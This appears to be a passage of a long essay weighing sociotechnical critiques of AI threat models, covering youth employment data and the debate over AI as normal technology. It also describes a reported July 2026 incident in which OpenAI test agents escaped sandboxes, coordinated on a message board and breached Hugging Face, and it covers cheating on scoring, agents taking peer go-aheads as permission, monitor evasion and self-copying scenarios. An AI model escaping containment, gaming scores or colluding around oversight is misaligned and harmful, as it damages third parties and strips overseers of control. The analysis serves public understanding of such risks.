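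The timing also counts against AI as the only cause. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an essay on the paper, points out that the junior share of new hires began to fall in early 2022 and was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes similar research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. However, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have also found reduced hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

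Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of the rival explanations on their own data. They compared young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then adjusted for other differences between those occupations.

| What they adjusted for | Gap in growth, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
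| Remote work, as Lambert and Schindler measure it | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Remote work explains little of the gap in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, even when they use Lambert and Schindler's measure of it. The two teams may disagree because Lambert and Schindler study hiring and job advertisements in four countries, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count the people employed at a fixed group of mostly large American firms. The gap is also wider at these firms than in national surveys.

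Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, roughly halving the gap, and with all three adjustments the gap is compatible with zero. Something other than AI may have been hurting young graduates, who tend to work in the exposed occupations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be replacing what people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. More adjustments of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

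Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. An 11 percent fall over three and a half years is much smaller, although it affected the group he was worried about and his deadline hasn't passed. The overall figures show that mass displacement had not occurred at these firms by June 2026, but it may still be delayed, because employment can look healthy until employers finish reorganising.

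If remote work is responsible, the gap should stop growing once employers have adjusted to it, whereas if AI is responsible, the gap should keep growing as models improve, most of all in occupations where AI does whole tasks. The gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, years after offices first closed for the pandemic. This somewhat favours the AI explanation, but employers may have taken years to notice that they were training beginners badly over video calls.

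## Whether AI systems that act on their own are an exception

Much of the sociotechnical case depends on people's decisions about whether to use AI. Employers, programmers and political campaigns all have to decide to use it before it changes much for them, and a hospital that distrusts a program can refuse to buy it. The best reply to the critique is that some AI systems can now take steps that nobody decided on. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, that works through a task without a person directing each step. If an agent can get into a computer network on its own and use its capabilities there, it completes the access and use stages of a threat model by itself, and critics expect people to hesitate, bargain or refuse at those stages.

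The autonomy objection is about AI systems that may do something the people in charge of them neither asked for nor expected. This differs from the way many older technologies have harmed people who never agreed to them. Children breathed the fumes of leaded petrol whether or not their parents drove, but people had chosen to sell the petrol and burn it.

Software that acts on its own has caused harm before. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from a technology think tank, describes how a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program in November 1988 to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in his code made it spread out of control and overwhelm some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. Nobody had to adopt Morris's program for it to spread. But it could only repeat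 the steps he had written, so programmers who took a copy apart overnight could work out how to stop it, whereas an AI agent can look for another route when one is blocked.

### The argument over normal technology

*AI is not normal technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's rejection of "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". It argues that earlier tools helped people act on their own thoughts, whereas AI imitates the thinking and can act on the result. On this view, slow adoption is evidence about the institutions adopting AI and says very little about AI itself. American factories took decades to get much out of electric motors, but that delay would not have been reassuring if the motors could have acted on their own outside the factories.

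The essay accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It also points out that engineering a pathogen doesn't require autonomous or widely used AI, only a system that makes the work easier for a few people. Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves said that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

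Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, wrote the AI Futures Project's reply. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, such as hospitals, when the pace of change will depend on the boldest. Most of the *AI 2027* scenario depends on three groups adopting AI: the companies that make it, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face few regulations, know how to use their own models and can start using a new one immediately.

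The two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The results differ so much that the surveys probably measured different things. Neither is much evidence about AI companies, whose use of AI matters most to Alexander's argument.

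Alexander also doubts that limits on what a system may do can replace alignment. He thinks such limits are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they give people more time. He compares relying on them later to using a good password against a foreign intelligence agency. People who face such an opponent take the usual precautions, but also try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the other side.

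Narayanan and Kapoor answered that Alexander was mostly talking past them and declined to reply point by point. They think risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They also think many of the limits on a system's power are outside it, so the system can't overcome them by improving its own design. That is why they say little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, although Alexander regards it as the main disagreement.

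Whether they are right depends on the kind of limit. A law that only licensed doctors may prescribe drugs doesn't get weaker when a model improves, but a software limit might, because a better model may find a flaw that the designers missed.

They also disagree about how much evidence a government should wait for. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, unlike nuclear war. Alexander replies that this distinction fails, because somebody with perfect foresight would put the chance of either at 0 or 100 percent. He compares the situation to early March 2020, when some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about. He mentions that other scares came to nothing, so the comparison is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it can't be used to estimate how likely this danger is. The original Knight Institute essay makes no forecast beyond the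 period it describes, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI progress will suddenly speed up.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept the agents away from the internet and from each other. Some of the agents found ways to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the agents' actions.

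METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, investigated how the agents behaved. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had never released.

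The agents were trying to score well on the test, but the attack did not improve their scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they had misread how OpenAI's scoring worked and kept looking for ways to make the cheating pass.

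The damage seems to have been limited. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some source-code repositories, among other things. Hugging Face found that no unauthorised change had reached the software it shipped.

The attack still supports much of what defenders of AI threat models claim. It happened even though Hugging Face had not adopted the model and OpenAI had not sold it to anyone, which is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise at deployment. The two could reply that OpenAI did deploy the model, in a sense, when it gave the agents tools and tasks. That's reasonable, but a company can do this in an afternoon without telling anyone outside. Most of the opportunities Narayanan and Kapoor see to intervene between the laboratory and society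 would then come too late.

In an office, asking before you act is a safeguard because the person you ask has some authority and may say no. One exchange also shows how this check can fail among AI agents. An agent had noted in its reasoning that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems would do real harm, and it stopped. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued.

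The critics' case rests mainly on what OpenAI did. It ran the models with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run them on these tests. One of its teams noticed the message board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May. The managers who dealt with a security problem on 5 July did not realise what this meant, so staff rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

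OpenAI later tested its usual precautions and found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This resembles Eric Trist's comparison of two coal faces, but OpenAI was assessing its own system, while Trist did not own the mine. METR and Redwood did not check OpenAI's claims because, as Greenblatt notes, the effectiveness of safeguards was beyond the scope of their external investigation.

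A hundredfold reduction may also be too small. Suppose 5 percent of agents would start an attack without the usual precautions and 0.05 percent would with them. Among 1,200 agents, the expected number falls from 60 to 0.6, but the chance that at least one will start an attack is still 45 percent. If that agent can recruit others, as some did in July, one may be enough. Some agents refused to take part and described the activity as unethical in their recorded reasoning, but their refusal did not stop the others.

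The Foundation for American Innovation explains the attack with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that very complex systems will sometimes fail in unexpected ways even when managed flawlessly. His theory is sociotechnical, but it isn't reassuring, because the organisation around the machine is part of what fails. Perrow concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation concludes instead that society can accept some accidents and learn from them, which is good advice only while the accidents are small.

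### Anthropic's breaches and a British test

Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Similar failures at several companies with different models and staff are harder to blame entirely on carelessness at OpenAI. But the companies also share practices, such as testing agents on difficult tasks in sandboxes that turn out to be insecure.

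In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a human maintainer (someone who decides which changes go into a piece of shared software) stopped an agent from going further by rejecting its malicious code. A critic of threat models would see this as the kind of ordinary social check that a capability test leaves out. The check worked because the agent needed somebody's approval and the maintainer spotted what was wrong with the code.

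Other results from the Institute are less reassuring. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running without the company's filters against cyberattacks, had in 29.2 percent of runs carried out a simulated attack that nobody requested. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent. If the simulated surroundings were the same, the increase must come from the model. However, these percentages come from simulations, where no victim calls the police and no employee shuts the system down.

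### Why technical safety needs a social model

OpenAI plans to train its agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. If this worked perfectly, and an agent never did anything its operator hadn't asked for, society would be safer from accidents like the one in July. But an operator who wanted to attack Hugging Face would also have a more reliable tool for doing so.

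Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who worries about human extinction, generalises this point in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024). He argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its safety depends on "the human environment in which the idea lands". An obedient model will help a user build an unsafe one. Tools for looking inside a model help developers understand what they are building, which can also help them build it faster. A truthful model can answer questions from someone doing something reckless. Critch adds that progress on alignment almost always speeds up AI development, because companies can sell a model that does what customers want.

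Critch therefore wants technical researchers to work out explicitly how other people will apply their ideas. This is close to what boyd and Kling ask for, but he wants it because the stakes are so high, not because he thinks threat models exaggerate them. Someone can consistently regard social context as decisive and still expect a catastrophe.

Großmann (2026) goes further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, claiming that alignment doesn't "compose", meaning that several systems can each behave as intended and still produce a harmful result together. For example, if a hundred banks each used an obedient agent to sell risky assets when prices fall, the agents could cause a crash together even though each did its job. The July attack is an imperfect example because the agents were already breaking rules individually, but their messages did affect how other agents acted. Großmann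 quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, partly because its peers were doing it.

Some of his stronger claims rest on mathematical results about worst cases, such as proofs that no general method can check every possible program for harmful behaviour. Engineers deal with this by building programs they can check, so the proofs don't show that a particular system is unsafe. His point about groups of agents is more useful here, because a company that tests its agents one at a time will miss whatever they do only when they interact, just as an experiment that changes one person's Facebook feed doesn't measure Facebook's effect on a country.

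### The response

If the critics are right, society should have noticed the attack and changed course, and to some extent it did. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists further reactions, including questions from Congress, disclosures by two other laboratories and a bill from Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence". Employees of AI laboratories also appealed in a letter on 28 July. Their opinion matters partly because their employers still need them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this sort of leverage as AI improves.

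On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also slowed down, pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. The company says it redirected staff and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI did this despite the competitive pressure that is supposed to make pausing impossible. The slowdown is also a clear example of the negative feedback that Petr Jedlička says gradual scenarios leave out.

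The August changes did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, so the pause must have begun around 20 September. The Press Trust of India gives the same date for the escape. If both are right, OpenAI reacted within about a day, compared with the almost two months it took to understand the first signs of trouble earlier in the year.

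At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release is a bigger sacrifice than a short pause, because a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't release. A threat model that assumes every capability will reach the public leaves out decisions like this.

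It is harder to tell whether the repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The July attack was the largest known case of unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents, but the company has told more than 100 organisations about such activity.

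The American government has mostly relied on AI companies' goodwill. On 29 September, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission, which can enforce existing consumer law, has separately opened an investigation into several AI companies.

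CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by the end of the year. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committees to meet by then. These commitments go beyond what was on the accord's original page, but there is no stated penalty for missing a deadline, and the deadlines don't apply to companies that never signed.

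Institutions also move much more slowly than agents. In July, the agents took three days to get from a new message board to Hugging Face's servers. If the companies keep to the new timetable, their minimum standards will arrive almost seven months later. After the Morris worm, the American government announced an emergency response team within about five weeks. But the team began with four part-time workers, and an international network of such teams took about fifteen years to build.

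Part of the response suggests that restrictions on AI models can hinder defence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face couldn't use leading American models to fight off the attack and had to use Chinese ones, because the Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities. Nvidia responded with an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort, but the complaint behind it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience.

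So far, the correction has been strong enough for accidents of this size. Hugging Face recovered, OpenAI changed its procedures, and the second escape did much less than the first. The same correction would be much too weak for an accident that did permanent damage in its first three days, because nearly everything useful in the response came later. Companies could make correction more likely to work by following METR's advice to log every incident of this kind and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

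### When the critique applies

Sociotechnical arguments work better for some dangers than for others, and autonomy is only one reason for the difference. The table below compares four dangers by conditions that affect how much time and opportunity people have to respond. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Danger | How many people must cooperate? | How fast does the harm unfold? | Can society reverse it? | How many actors must adopt AI? |
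|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | A few to run the campaign, and many voters who respond to it | Weeks or months | Partly, if the next election is fair | One can try, but it needs a large audience |
| Job loss | Many managers, and customers who accept the result | Years | Partly, through new jobs and benefits | Thousands of employers |
| Engineered pathogen | One or a few attackers, and perhaps a careless supplier | Days or weeks once it spreads | Not the deaths, though vaccines and quarantine may limit them | One |
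| Loss of control of an AI agent | The developer's staff at first, and possibly nobody later | Days for the July attack, unknown for anything larger | Yes for the July attack, no for a permanent takeover | One developer |

The critique is strongest for job loss, because thousands of employers have to reorganise, each can do it well or badly, and governments have years to react. It is also strong for elections, unless the result is very close.

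An engineered pathogen is at the other extreme, because it spreads without anyone having to believe or adopt anything. Institutions matter most before its release, when a supplier can refuse an order or an attacker can fail at the lab work, as nearly everyone in the biology trial did. After release, institutions can only limit the harm.

The number of actors makes a large difference even if all of them are equally careful. Suppose 200 organisations have a powerful AI system and each has a 1 percent chance of using it recklessly in a given year. If the harm adds up evenly, as job losses roughly do, good average behaviour is enough to contain it, because society can expect about 1 percent of the harm it would suffer if all 200 were reckless. But good average behaviour does little to prevent an epidemic that a single reckless organisation could start, because the chance that at least one of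 the 200 is reckless that year is 87 percent.

Loss of control is the hardest to classify. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish the initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the loss of any realistic chance to recover, and they insist that each needs its own evidence. The July attack is good evidence for the initial failure and some evidence for spread, since the agents crossed from one company's systems into another's. It also shows that people can be slow to intervene, but it is no evidence that they would be unable to, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests and OpenAI could end the tests once it understood what was happening.

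A more capable system might copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, and then it would no longer need the developer's cooperation. Whether it could keep running would depend on who owned those computers, who paid for the electricity and how quickly somebody noticed. These are social factors, but a threat modeller can fairly say that nobody has tested whether they would stop a system that was trying to get round them.

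People could also lose control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, by handing over one decision after another. This gradual loss belongs closer to job loss in the table, because it would involve many organisations and probably take many years. Sienicki and Sienicki would count it as permanent disempowerment only if people lost every realistic means of taking the decisions back. A ministry that lets AI assess benefit claims can still return the work to people if it has kept officials who know how to do it, but this becomes harder with each year it goes without such officials.
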